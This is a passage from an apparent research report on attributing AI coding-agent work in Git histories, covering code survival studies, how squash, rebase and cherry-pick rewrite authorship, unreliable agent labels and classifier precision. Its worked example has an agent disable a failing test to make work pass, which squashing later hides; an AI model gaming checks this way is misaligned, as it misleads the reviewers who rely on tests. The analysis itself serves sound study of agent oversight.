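Earlier studies reached different conclusions about agent code, but they also measured different things. Rahman and colleagues used their own data to re-run the methods of five of these studies: Popescu and colleagues, Xia and Miller, Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Study | What it followed | What it found |
|---|---|---|
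| Popescu and colleagues | Lines from the first commit of each pull request, for up to three weeks | Human lines survived longer than those of all five agents |
| Xia and Miller | Lines in 182 repositories, for up to a year | No significant difference in survival, but more corrective changes to agent code |
| Kraishan | Later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, for 90 days | Less change than human code for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor; about the same for Codex and Devin |
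| Sawada and colleagues | Files that agents had created | People did about 83% of the later maintenance |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Fixes to merged pull requests, for 30 days | Agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix |

Some of these results are compatible. Code can last longer overall and still need more bug fixes, since people also change code to extend it. But in the re-runs, altering a single choice changed the result of each of the five methods. Rahman and colleagues did confirm Xia and Miller's finding that agent code as a whole lasts about as long as human code in the same repositories, but the finding about corrective changes depended on the method used to classify a commit's purpose.

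Many studies infer a commit's purpose from keywords in its message, which can cause serious errors. In their previous study, Rahman and colleagues found that the keyword "auth" could match the "Co-authored-by" trailer. With that error, preventive work seemed to make up 29.7 percent of the commits that modified agent code and 18.8 percent of those that modified human code. Part of this apparent difference came from the trailer that credited the agent.

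*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) adds another contrary result, from 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests. It tracked named pieces of code, such as functions, and found that 7.33 percent of those from agents later disappeared, compared with 4.10 percent of those from humans. The median time to disappearance was 3 days for agent code and 34 days for human code. These medians describe only a small minority of the code, since over 90 percent in both groups stayed. An agent may also have replaced some of its own short-lived functions in its next pull request.

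### Who maintains agent code

Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the later modifications to agent code under every unit and time window they tried, whether or not they took co-author trailers into account. When an agent did modify agent code, it was almost always the one that had written it. Sawada and colleagues put the human share at about 83 percent, based on commits to 508 files.

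Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this, but they cover only fixes, which are a small part of maintenance. Of the pull requests behind the 263 fixes to merged agent pull requests that they checked, the same agent had opened 69.6 percent and people only 27.4 percent. Only 4.5 percent of the merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days. By contrast, later commits had modified about 23 percent of the agent lines that Rahman and colleagues tracked by the end of 2025, counting every line equally.

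People and agents also tend to do different kinds of follow-up work. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) examined pull requests that refer back to an agent's earlier one. When a person made the reference, 48 percent of the pull requests added or updated functionality and 30 percent fixed something. When an agent made it, 27 percent added or updated functionality and 46 percent fixed something. Agents may therefore make most of the fixes even though people make most of the changes.

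However, the agent that opens a fix may not have found the bug. Copilot opened 38 of the 40 fixes to its own merged pull requests, but a person could have noticed each bug, described it and assigned the fix to Copilot. The commits would attribute the fix to Copilot, and only an issue or a comment, if anyone wrote one, would show who had found the bug.

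## How squashing, rebasing and cherry-picking rewrite the record

The commit that credits an agent with a fix may not be the one the agent made. Developers and maintainers often replace commits with new ones before or during a merge, and the new ones can have a different author and date even if they contain the same code.

Git identifies each commit by a checksum of the project's files, the commit's metadata and its parents' identifiers. Replacing one commit therefore gives a new identifier to every commit that builds on it, a snowball effect described in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025). For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the third commit's message on a ten-commit branch produces eight new commits, although their files are unchanged.

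### Rewriting commits on a branch

When a developer amends the latest commit, the replacement keeps the original author, and the original message is the starting point for the new one, according to Git's manual. Trailers therefore stay unless the developer deletes them. The author date also stays, but the committer fields record who amended the commit and when. If a developer amends an agent's commit to add 40 lines, Git still records the agent as the author of the whole commit. The developer can use an option to become the recorded author, and can enter any name and date because Git doesn't check them.

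Rebasing replays a series of commits onto a different starting point. Developers use it to move their work on top of changes others have made since they began. According to Git's manual, Git lists the commits on the branch that have no equivalent at the new starting point, then applies their changes one by one. Each copy keeps the original author, author date and message but gets a new committer date. A long gap between the two dates can suggest that somebody rewrote the commit, though Git also has options that make the dates equal.

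In an interactive rebase, Git opens a list of commits in a text editor, where the developer can reorder, drop or split them, reword their messages, or fold them together with "squash" or "fixup". Both commands attribute the combined commit to the author of the first one. "Squash" joins the messages into a draft, while "fixup" discards the later commit's message, including any trailers. If a developer uses "fixup" to fold a correction into an agent's commit, the developer's name appears only in the committer field.

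Git's manual warns that reordering and editing commits usually creates intermediate steps that nobody has tested. A commit in the middle of a rewritten branch may therefore contain a version of the project that neither the agent nor the developer ever ran.

Cherry-picking copies the change from one chosen commit onto another branch, where Git records it as a new commit. The author, author date and message carry over. Git adds a note naming the original commit only if the developer uses the "-x" option. Without the note, researchers can still match the two commits by comparing their changes, unless somebody had to adapt the change to fit the other branch.

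All of these operations take place on the developer's machine. If the branch is already public, the developer has to force-push it, which makes the public branch point to the new commits instead of the old ones. Force-pushing can make commit counts misleading. If a developer responds to a review by amending a pull request's only commit and force-pushing it, the pull request still has one commit. Watanabe and colleagues looked for pull requests with more than one commit, so they missed revisions of this kind.

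### The three merge methods on GitHub

GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge a pull request. The default method adds the original commits and a merge commit that joins them to the target branch. A squash merge combines the changes into one new commit. A rebase merge copies each commit onto the target branch without a merge commit.

The author of a squash commit is whoever opened the pull request. GitHub credited only that person until it announced, in *Improved attribution when squashing commits*, that it would list every commit author in the pull request as a co-author. That list doesn't show who made which changes, and GitHub warns that squashing loses information about who wrote the original commits and when they made specific changes. The person merging can now see the author's name before confirming, a change described in *Git commit author shown when squash merging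 a pull request* (2022).

The message of a squash commit depends on the project's settings. According to GitHub's *Configuring commit squashing for pull requests*, the default for a pull request with several commits is its title and a list of the commits. Projects can instead choose the title alone, the title with commit details, or the title with the pull request's description, and the person merging can edit the message. A title-only message can leave useful evidence out of the default branch, such as the session-log links in Copilot's commit messages, which GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes as permanent.

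A rebase merge on GitHub keeps each commit's author and message, but it always creates a new identifier, updates the committer information and drops signature verification. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now signs every commit. The signature is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. It applies only to the original commit, so a squash merge loses it too.

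The operations below all create commits with new identifiers and, by default, new committer dates. A force push creates no commits and only changes which commits the public branch contains.

| Operation | Files | Author and author date | Message and trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend | Old version plus any new edits | Kept | Kept as a draft |
| Rebase with "squash" | Several changes combined | Those of the first commit | Joined in a draft |
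| Rebase with "fixup" | Several changes combined | Those of the first commit | Only those of the first commit |
| Squash merge | All changes combined | Whoever opened the pull request; time of the merge | Editable default, with commit authors as co-authors |
| Rebase merge | Each change copied | Kept | Kept |
| Cherry-pick | One change copied | Kept | Kept; original commit named only on request |

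### One pull request, several histories

Suppose a developer opens a pull request with five commits that add a feature for exporting a table as a text file. Each commit's author field names whoever made it.

| Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Adds the feature (200 lines) |
| 2 | Agent | Adds tests (80 lines) |
| 3 | Agent | Adds one line that disables a failing test |
| 4 | Developer | Deletes that line and rewrites 30 lines of the feature |
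| 5 | Agent | Renames a function, which changes 12 lines |

The test failed because the export left out the last row of the table. The agent disabled the test, and the developer restored it and fixed the export. The agent's renaming then changed 7 lines in the tests and 5 in the feature, including 2 of the 30 lines the developer had rewritten. The finished code has 280 lines.

Git's blame command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file, along with that commit's author. After an ordinary merge, all five commits are in the default branch's history, and blame attributes 252 lines to the agent and 28 to the developer. It credits the agent with the 2 lines where only the function's name changed. Commit 3 doesn't appear in the blame output because the one line it added is no longer in the file. Readers have to read the individual commits to find out that the agent disabled a test.

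A squash merge removes that possibility. The five commits added 323 lines and deleted 43, but the squashed commit shows 280 added lines and no deletions. The line that disabled the test does not appear, because commit 3 added it and commit 4 deleted it. Blame now attributes all 280 lines to the developer, who opened the pull request, and the agent appears only as a co-author in the commit message. If the agent had opened the same pull request, blame would attribute all of them to the agent, including the developer's fix.

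A rebase merge copies the five commits, so the disabled test stays visible and blame shows the same 252 and 28 lines as after an ordinary merge. The copies have new identifiers, and no merge commit marks where the pull request begins and ends.

Now suppose the maintainer cherry-picks only commit 1. The default branch receives the agent's original 200 lines, including the bug that leaves out the last row, but not the tests or the developer's fix. Someone reading the history might conclude that the agent wrote no tests and that nobody checked its work. GitHub marks a pull request as merged when its commits become part of the target branch, but the cherry-picked copy has a different identifier, so the pull request remains unmerged. If the maintainer then closes it, a study of merge rates will count it as rejected even though the project uses the agent's code.

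The developer could also fold all five commits into the first with "fixup" and force-push the result before an ordinary merge. Git would then record the agent as the author of all the changes.

| Route to the default branch | Disabled test visible in its history | Lines attributed to the agent | Lines attributed to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | Yes | 252 | 28 |
| Squash merge, developer opened the pull request | No | 0 | 280 |
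| Squash merge, agent opened the pull request | No | 280 | 0 |
| Rebase merge | Yes | 252 | 28 |
| Cherry-pick of commit 1 | No | 200 | 0 |
| "Fixup", then merge commit | No | 280 | 0 |

Under Claude Code's usual convention, all five commits would list the developer as the author and the agent as a co-author in a trailer. Git blame would then attribute every line to the developer after any of the three merge methods, because it reads the author field and not the trailers.

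The merge method also affects the measured rate of bad behaviour. One of the agent's four commits disables a test, so the rate measured on the default branch would be 25 percent after an ordinary merge or a rebase merge, but no such commit would appear there after a squash merge.

### How common squash merges are

GitHub normally ends the title of a squash commit with the pull request's number, as in "Add table export (#42)". Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, searched for this pattern in World of Code, an archive that combines project histories from many hosting sites. In data running to October 2025, they found at least one recognisable squash merge in 132,251 of 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each, or 39 percent, up from 18 percent in 2016.

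A project that squashed one pull request counts the same as a project that squashes all of them, so the 39 percent is a poor guide to the share of commits that come from squash merges. It probably also underestimates how many projects squash. Bock and colleagues point out that projects can customise the titles of their squash commits, and their search would miss titles that leave out the pull request number.

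The rise since 2016 is harder to interpret. GitHub introduced squash merging that year, so either projects adopted it very quickly or the pattern also matches other commits, such as those with hand-typed titles. The 2025 figure equals the share of projects that have ever had a squash merge, which suggests that the yearly figures are running totals. If so, a project stays in the count after a single squash merge, and the share could rise even if squashing became no more frequent.

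To see how much detail squashing can remove, Bock and colleagues counted the commits in merged pull requests from eight widely used projects that squash at least some of the time. The share of pull requests with more than one commit ranged from 35 percent in React, a library for building user interfaces, to 65 percent in Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library. Across all eight projects, it was about 47 percent of some 192,000 pull requests. The average pull request had between 2.6 and 7.3 commits, depending on the project, and the largest had 9,187.

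Some of those pull requests kept their separate commits, because some of the projects also use other merge methods. The history of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, contains both ordinary merges and squash merges. But a pull request with a single commit may have had several before its developer squashed them and force-pushed the branch.

Bock and colleagues warn that a squash merge can combine a bug and its fix in the same commit. Researchers who trace bugs to the commits that introduced them can't find such a bug. In the example, the missing last row was the agent's mistake, but the squashed history contains neither the mistake nor the correction. Squashing therefore makes an agent's published work look better when people catch its errors during review, but not when everyone misses them.

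Squashing is a particular problem for comparisons between agents, because the merge method varies from project to project. If one agent's users mostly work in projects that squash, that agent will appear to make fewer, larger and cleaner commits than an identical agent whose users work elsewhere. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing whole pull requests, or comparing commits only within projects that always merge the same way.

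### Altered histories in public repositories

A squash merge adds a commit to the default branch without removing anything from it. Rapaport and colleagues instead studied once-public commits that later disappeared from a repository or one of its branches. They used Software Heritage, an archive that periodically visits public repositories and keeps a copy of each state it finds. They counted a history as altered if a commit present at one visit was missing at the next.

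Rapaport and colleagues' data, from August 2024, contained 111 million Git repositories that the archive had visited at least twice. About 1.22 million of these, or 1.1 percent, had an altered history. They traced the alterations to 8.7 million commits that had changed directly, rather than getting a new identifier only because an earlier commit had changed.

In 76.8 percent of the 8.7 million cases, the alteration changed or removed files or split their contents across several commits, and in 13.3 percent it changed only metadata. The remaining commits survived unchanged on a different branch. The author field changed in 667,424 of the 1.16 million metadata-only cases. Some of these changes may only have corrected an email address, but they show that the name on a public commit can change after publication. The true number of author changes is probably higher, because the method can't detect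 changes to metadata when the files changed too.

Pull request branches accounted for 37.6 percent of the alterations and main branches for 11.4 percent. Another 9.6 percent came from branches created by Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies automatically. In repositories with at least 100 stars, only 1.8 percent of the alterations affected the main branch, while 56 percent affected pull requests. Anyone studying popular projects can therefore be fairly confident that the default branch has not been altered, but much less confident that a pull request still contains its first version.

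Altered histories were more common in popular repositories, affecting about 3.3 percent of those with 1,000 or more stars, compared with 0.3 percent of those with one star or none. Popular projects probably have more pull requests to rewrite. If the archive also visits them more often, it will detect more of the alterations.

The 1.1 percent figure is a minimum, because the archive can detect that a commit was removed only if it copied that commit earlier. If it copies a repository on 1 March and 1 June, neither copy will show that a developer pushed a branch on 10 April and replaced it on 12 April. Several rewrites between two visits count as one. The archive also never receives the original version of work that a developer rewrites before the first push. Most tidying probably happens then, since rewriting is easiest before anyone else has a copy.

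The data also predate the rapid adoption of coding agents in early 2025. Rewriting may have become more common since then, because asking an agent to run an interactive rebase or a force push takes less effort than doing it by hand. Researchers could check this with a newer copy of the archive.

### Why developers prefer a clean history

Developers have good reasons to rewrite their commits. Interactive rebasing exists for this purpose, and Git's manual treats preparing a series of commits as a normal step between writing the code and submitting it. tenthirtyam's *Squash and Merge* (2026) argues that squash merges should be the default because the main branch should record the history of the project, not an afternoon of debugging. thoughtbot's *Auto-squashing Git Commits* similarly argues that someone who runs `git blame` on a puzzling line should find a commit that explains a meaningful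 change, not a typo fix.

The programmer Mark Seemann has objected that squashing destroys information. Griffiths, in *In Defence of Squash Commits*, replies that hosting sites such as GitHub keep the original commits on the pull request's page, so readers see a summary in the main history and can click through to the details. Griffiths's example is a squash commit from Microsoft's .NET project whose title states the developer's goal. The message on one of the original commits, about fixing some names and parsing the right attribute, makes little sense on its own.

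This is a convincing defence of squash merges on GitHub, but it doesn't extend to rewriting in private. Griffiths sometimes uses a rebase to remove the least useful commits before merging, and would ideally erase some of them from the pull request's record as well. The article also compares squashing to building a feature on an experimental branch, discarding it and starting again on a new one. The two may well be equivalent for a maintainer, but they are very different for someone studying an agent, because the squashed pull request still has a public page with the failed attempts and the discarded branch does not.

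The commits that maintainers find least useful are often the most informative about an agent. For example, when an agent disables a failing test in one commit and restores it in another, the two commits together add nothing to the project, but they are direct evidence of how the agent responded to the failure.

### Recovering the original commits

The commits behind a squash merge on GitHub are usually easy to recover. The number in the squash commit's title identifies the pull request, whose "Commits" tab lists the original commits. In the example, anyone could open this tab and find the commit that disabled the test. Griffiths notes that GitHub also lets users browse the project as it stood at any of these commits and create a new branch from there.

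GitHub stores a reference for each pull request, named "pull/42/head" for number 42, which points to the last commit on the pull request's branch. An ordinary copy of the repository doesn't include these references, so researchers have to request them separately. A study that only downloads repositories and reads their default branches will miss the original commits, even though they are public.

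If a developer keeps working on the same branch after a squash merge and opens a second pull request from it, GitHub lists the old commits again. A researcher who adds up commits across pull requests would count some of the agent's work twice.

Force pushes make recovery harder because the stored reference moves to the new version of the branch, but GitHub records the last commit before and after each force push. Coelho, Tsantalis and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests*, used these records to reconstruct earlier versions of pull requests in the Apache Software Foundation's Java projects. Starting from the last commit before the push, they traced parent commits back to the point where the new version began. In one case, this recovered the twelve original commits behind a single commit. They recovered 53,915 commits from 16,668 merged pull requests.

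Coelho and colleagues excluded rebased pull requests from their analysis. A rebase can bring in other people's changes from elsewhere in the project, so comparing the old and new versions no longer shows only the developer's own revisions. The method also depends on GitHub still having the old commits.

Software Heritage may still have the original commits when GitHub no longer does. It archives pull request references and ordinary branches, and its copies survive later rewrites. Rapaport and colleagues found files that appeared to contain passwords or private keys in the archived histories of about 75,000 repositories whose developers had since removed them. But the archive had visited about 199 million of its more than 310 million projects and packages only once or not at all, so for most of them it has no earlier version to compare with a later one.

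None of these sources contains commits that never left the developer's machine. If the developer in the example had dropped commit 3 and combined the other four before the first push, the pull request page, the stored reference and Software Heritage would each contain only the combined commit. The disabled test would remain only in the session log and, until Git deleted the old commits, in the developer's reflog.

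## Commits with missing or mistaken agent labels

Researchers who recover every original commit still have to work out which ones an agent contributed to. Git has no field for this, so they search for traces such as an agent's name in a trailer. Developers, maintainers and software companies influence whether these traces appear. As a result, much agent work is unlabeled, and some work that people did alone is attributed to an agent.

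### How studies identify agent commits

Robbes and colleagues maintain search rules that cover 63 agents and several types of trace, each of which can mislead in a different way. In the updated version of their adoption study, they list 79 rules for author and co-author names, 93 for files, 20 for branch names and 4 for the labels that people or tools attach to pull requests.

| Trace | Example | Why it can mislead |
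|---|---|---|
| Account name | Copilot's account as author | An agent on a developer's machine usually commits under the developer's name |
| Email address | An Anthropic address for Claude | Git doesn't check it, and anyone can change it |
| Trailer | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Users can delete it, and software can add it to human work |
| Branch name | A name beginning with "codex/" | Users can change the prefix |
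| Pull request label | "codex" | People or automated jobs can remove it |
| Configuration or guidance file | CLAUDE.md | It suggests that someone set up an agent, but not which commits the agent made |

Studies combine these traces differently. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* used account names, author names, email addresses and trailers to identify 302,600 commits. It did not use configuration files, because they don't show which commits an agent made. Horikawa and colleagues attributed a commit to Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Jules only if the agent's account was the author, and to Claude Code if a trailer credited Claude. They left out Codex because these rules don't find its commits.

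Robbes and colleagues identify Codex-assisted commits through pull requests. If a branch name or label points to an agent, they count every commit by the pull request's author as agent-assisted. This method finds commits that other studies miss, but it also includes any that the developer wrote by hand. When a squash merge combines several commits and an agent helped with only some of them, the entire resulting commit counts as agent-assisted.

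Some file and co-author names are ambiguous signs of agent use. The coding agent Aider recommends a guidance file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use that name for rules aimed at human contributors, so Robbes and colleagues dropped it from their list. Dozens of agents read AGENTS.md, so its presence doesn't show which one was used. A rule that looks only for a co-author named "Claude" could also match a person.

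Mistaken agent labels seem to be rare. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 commits that their rules had flagged and found 8 clear errors and 19 borderline cases. They found one error among about 400 pull requests. However, these checks mainly establish that a trace refers to an agent, not how much of the work the agent did.

### Agent work without a label

Missing labels are a much bigger problem than mistaken ones. Using data from October 2025, Robbes and colleagues reported that more than 40 percent of projects with signs of agent use had no labelled commits. About 20 percent of projects with agent files kept all of those files out of the repository. The researchers identified these files from .gitignore, which lists files for Git to leave out.

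The updated adoption study, with data from February 2026, gives slightly lower figures. Of 128,018 projects, 15,467 contained agent files or named them in .gitignore. Among these, 39.0 percent had no labelled commits, and 16.8 percent mentioned agent files only in .gitignore.

Some of these projects may not use agents. Their developers may have tried one and given up, or copied a standard .gitignore file that already listed the names. Others have had little activity. Among projects with at least 10 commits since they adopted an agent, only 26.7 percent had no labelled commits.

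Many projects show the opposite pattern, with labelled commits but no agent files.

| Traces in the project | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Agent files and labelled commits | 9,440 |
| Agent files only | 6,027 |
| Labelled commits only | 12,951 |
| Neither | 99,600 |

The first three groups total 28,418 projects, or 22.2 percent, which is the study's lower estimate of adoption. The higher estimate, 28.7 percent, also includes projects that use agents without leaving either kind of trace. To estimate their number, Robbes and colleagues assumed that adopters without agent files are as likely to have labelled commits as adopters with agent files, a rate of 61.03 percent. The 12,951 projects with only labelled commits would then be 61.03 percent of about 21,220 adopters without agent files, leaving about 8,270 with neither agent files nor labelled commits.

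Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It works only if being caught in one round doesn't affect the chance of being caught in the other. With agents, the two kinds of trace are probably related, since a developer who keeps agent files private may also prefer unlabelled commits. The study's own counts support this: labelled commits appeared in 64.5 percent of projects with visible agent files, but in 43.7 percent of those that mentioned the files only in .gitignore. If the lower rate applied to all adopters without visible files, total adoption would be about 35 percent. That figure is too high if many of the .gitignore entries come from copied lists, but it shows that adoption could exceed 28.7 percent.

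Developers have several ways to avoid labels. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. An administrator could therefore remove the label from a whole team's future commits with one setting. Robbes and colleagues also mention an automated job that removed the labels Codex had added to pull requests, and suspect that a sizeable share of developers who use agents commit by hand.

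### Agent work in the human comparison group

Studies that compare agents with people often treat work without an agent label as human. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, tested this assumption on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests used in many studies of coding agents. AIDev's human group contains 6,618 pull requests, classified by the account that submitted them. Ghaleb searched their text and found explicit signs of an agent in 334, or 5.0 percent. The signs included trailers naming a tool, "Generated with" lines and links to agent sessions.

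The comparison of how often functions later disappeared, described earlier, also used 6,618 human pull requests, presumably the same ones.

The 5.0 percent is a minimum, because it counts only pull requests that disclosed the agent. Ghaleb also trained a classifier on pull requests with all such signs removed. It rated 693 of the pull requests labeled human, or 10.5 percent, as more likely than not to be an agent's. About 130 of the 693 (18.8 percent) contained an explicit sign, so the classifier missed roughly 200 of the 334 that openly named an agent. It could miss undisclosed ones at a similar rate, so the 10.5 percent may not be an upper bound, as Ghaleb treats it. However, some of the 693 are probably human work that reads like an agent's.

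Inspecting code doesn't always show whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. The commits had no agent label, so a study that treats unlabelled commits as human would count them as the contributor's own work.

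### When Visual Studio Code credited Copilot by default

In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, began naming Copilot as a co-author of users' commits without telling them. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* traces this to a setting Microsoft introduced in March, which adds a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" trailer to commits and was initially off. In April a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default to "all", and a member of the editor's team approved the change on 16 April without a release note.

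By design, the "all" setting credited Copilot for any commit that involved AI, even one where the developer had only accepted a line completion. The setting also malfunctioned, and developers reported that the trailer appeared even after they had disabled all of the editor's AI features. The editor added the trailer after the user had finished writing the commit message, so users had no chance to notice and delete it before committing. One developer discarded a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand and still found Copilot credited in the history.

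The default seems to have changed more than once. heise's *WTF* reports a test of version 1.118 in which the default was "chatAndAgent", apparently a narrower option. Horikawa and colleagues, citing Microsoft's statement about the episode, write that the default changed in three consecutive releases. The same trailer could therefore appear whether an agent had written the code, Copilot had completed one line, or the user hadn't used Copilot at all.

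The team member who had approved the change apologised publicly for not reviewing it carefully enough, and explained that some customers expected the feature and that similar tools already did the same. Microsoft then turned the setting off by default and fixed the error that had credited Copilot for work it had no part in. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes one user who feared that the trailer would make it look as though they had used AI their employer hadn't approved.

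A change to the editor can't correct existing commits. Removing the trailer from a public history requires rewriting the history, and many developers probably didn't think that was worth the trouble. It is unclear how many commits still carry the trailer.

The adoption study's data end in February 2026, before any of this happened. Horikawa and colleagues used data that include those months, but they identified Copilot by its account rather than by trailers, so the episode could not have added false Copilot commits. A study that counts Copilot trailers from that spring could be seriously wrong.

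### Why projects disagree about crediting agents

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the Linux kernel's rule on "Assisted-by" trailers grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers and first shipped with Linux 7.0. In the draft that Van Assche (2026) quoted on the kernel's mailing list, the stated reason for the trailer is to track the changing role of AI in kernel development.

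In another message to the list, Corbet (2026) recalled two more practical reasons for labeling commits. If a court ruled that a particular model's output infringed copyright, maintainers could use the labels to find the commits it might have affected. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet declined to guess whether either use would ever prove helpful.

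Corbet was replying to Brauner, whose patch to shorten the trailer started a wider argument in July 2026. Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core group of contributors ignored the rule. Corbet agreed that people widely ignored it and thought the project should either enforce it or abandon it. In the first test release of Linux 7.2, 706 commits had the trailer, about 5 percent of the total. Nobody knows how many should have had it, and Corbet ended by asking what the others thought the real share was.

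A commit can also lack a label even though the contributor disclosed using an agent. Corbet circulated Brauner's patch again later that month, with a note that at least one maintainer removed "Assisted-by" trailers before applying patches. A year earlier, in a discussion quoted by Gilbert (2025), a kernel developer had suggested putting the credit in a part of the patch email that reviewers can read but Git leaves out of the commit, arguing that the information matters only during review.

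Others wanted the trailer to describe the work in more detail and the product in less. Ryabitsev (2026) had taught an agent to add notes such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Such notes would help research on authorship, since a co-author trailer doesn't distinguish an agent that designed a feature from one that only wrote its tests. But they would make models harder to compare, and they rely on the agent to describe its own contribution correctly.

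Brauner proposed letting each part of the kernel set its own rule, and later claimed that most people in the discussion favoured removing the general requirement. If different parts did adopt different rules, the share of labelled commits would vary within a single repository for reasons unrelated to how much people used agents.

Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, went further in July 2026 by merging sedited's *doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors*, which added one line to the project's documentation. In the proposal, sedited argues that contributors must take responsibility for understanding their changes, and that anyone listed as a co-author must be able to fully understand the commit. One reviewer compared agents to compilers and spelling checkers, and worried that crediting them would dilute the human author's responsibility. The same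 reviewer named two models that had proofread the comment and said they were not its co-authors.

As that note shows, a project can reject agents as co-authors without wanting to hide their use. It seems fair to ask people to take responsibility for what they submit. But contributors who follow Bitcoin Core's advice will leave agent labels out, so researchers can't conclude from the lack of labels that the project's contributors don't use agents.

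### Recognising agents from the content of their work

If labels are unreliable, researchers might try to recognise an agent's work from the text and code alone. In Ghaleb's earlier study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), a classifier achieved an F1 score of 97.2 percent at identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of all the items sought that the classifier flags).

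That task was easier because every pull request came from one of the five agents, so the classifier never had to decide whether a person had written one. Some of the clues also indirectly revealed the agents' labels. Ghaleb later pointed out that an agent's trailer adds a line to the commit message, so a classifier that measures message length can detect the trailer without using its text.

*AgenTag* removed trailers, links and tool names before taking any measurements. It also tested the harder task of separating agents from people, and reached an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. It scored 0.85 using only the pull request's description and 0.65 using only the code. The human pull requests came from more popular projects than the agent ones, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the projects instead. When Ghaleb used only projects with both agent and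 human pull requests, and tested the description-based version on projects it hadn't seen, the score fell to 0.81.

Real repositories contain far more human commits than labelled agent ones, unlike experiments that use equal numbers for convenience. Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under this imbalance. They collected 7,837,946 commits from the default branches of 1,226 established repositories over three 15-month periods, one before AI assistants, one after AI assistants but before agents, and one from June 2025 to August 2026. The last period contains 2,654,096 human commits and 169,761 agent commits. Claude Code accounts for 83 percent of the agent commits.

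The researchers removed the lines that credited an agent and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They then trained several detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. One detector used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with 32 numerical features such as message length and the mix of file types in the change. Another used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one commit but rare in others.

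### Why a detector can rank well and still label badly

TF-IDF did best on the full test set, with a ROC AUC of 0.859. This means it scored a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human commit 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Yet only 33.2 percent of the commits it flagged were labelled as agent commits.

Both figures can be true because agent commits are rare. They made up 5.9 percent of the test set, and TF-IDF found 49.7 percent of them. For every 100,000 commits, that works out as follows:

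| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 2,930 | 2,970 | 5,900 |
| Human commits | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| All commits | 8,830 | 91,170 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6.3 percent of the human commits, but there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones by two to one. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the number of commits of each kind, because it compares one agent commit with one human commit at a time.

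If r is the recall, f the share of human commits wrongly flagged and s the share of commits that come from agents, then:

- Precision = r × s ÷ (r × s + f × (1 − s))

If agents made 5.9 percent of the commits, the detector's precision is about 33 percent. If they made half, its precision would be about 89 percent. A detector that performs well in a balanced experiment can therefore be of little use for labelling a real repository.

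Horikawa and colleagues observed this effect over time. They trained an XGBoost detector on June 2025 data and left it unchanged. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8 to 32.0 percent by August 2026, while Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3 to 10.8 percent. The detector hadn't improved, and it found at most 9.1 percent of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

Missing labels make the true precision uncertain, since some of the 5,900 flags counted as wrong in the table may be on unlabelled agent commits. If 5 percent of the commits counted as human were an agent's, and TF-IDF flagged half of those, about 2,340 of the wrong flags would be correct. Precision would then be about 60 percent, and two in five flagged commits would still be human. These rates are only illustrative, and developers who hide an agent's involvement may also shorten its messages, which would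 make those commits harder to detect.

More advanced models didn't solve the problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached a ROC AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, about the same as XGBoost and TF-IDF. If the sample had contained the real share of agent commits, its precision would have been 14.3 percent.

### What the detectors recognise

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages from the same period. A simple model that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had a ROC AUC of 0.789, close to XGBoost's 0.792 with all 32 features. Without any information about the message, XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.645.

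Horikawa and colleagues then paired agent commits with human commits from the same repository and month, in the same programming language, and in the same ranges for message length, changed lines and changed files. With this matching, XGBoost's ROC AUC for Claude Code dropped from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. For Copilot, it dropped from 0.824 to 0.692.

Detection also became harder when the detector had never seen the agent before.

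| Test | XGBoost | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all test commits | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| Claude Code, commits of similar size | 0.543 | 0.600 |
| Claude Code, absent from training | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot, commits of similar size | 0.692 | 0.737 |
| Copilot, absent from training | 0.706 | 0.630 |

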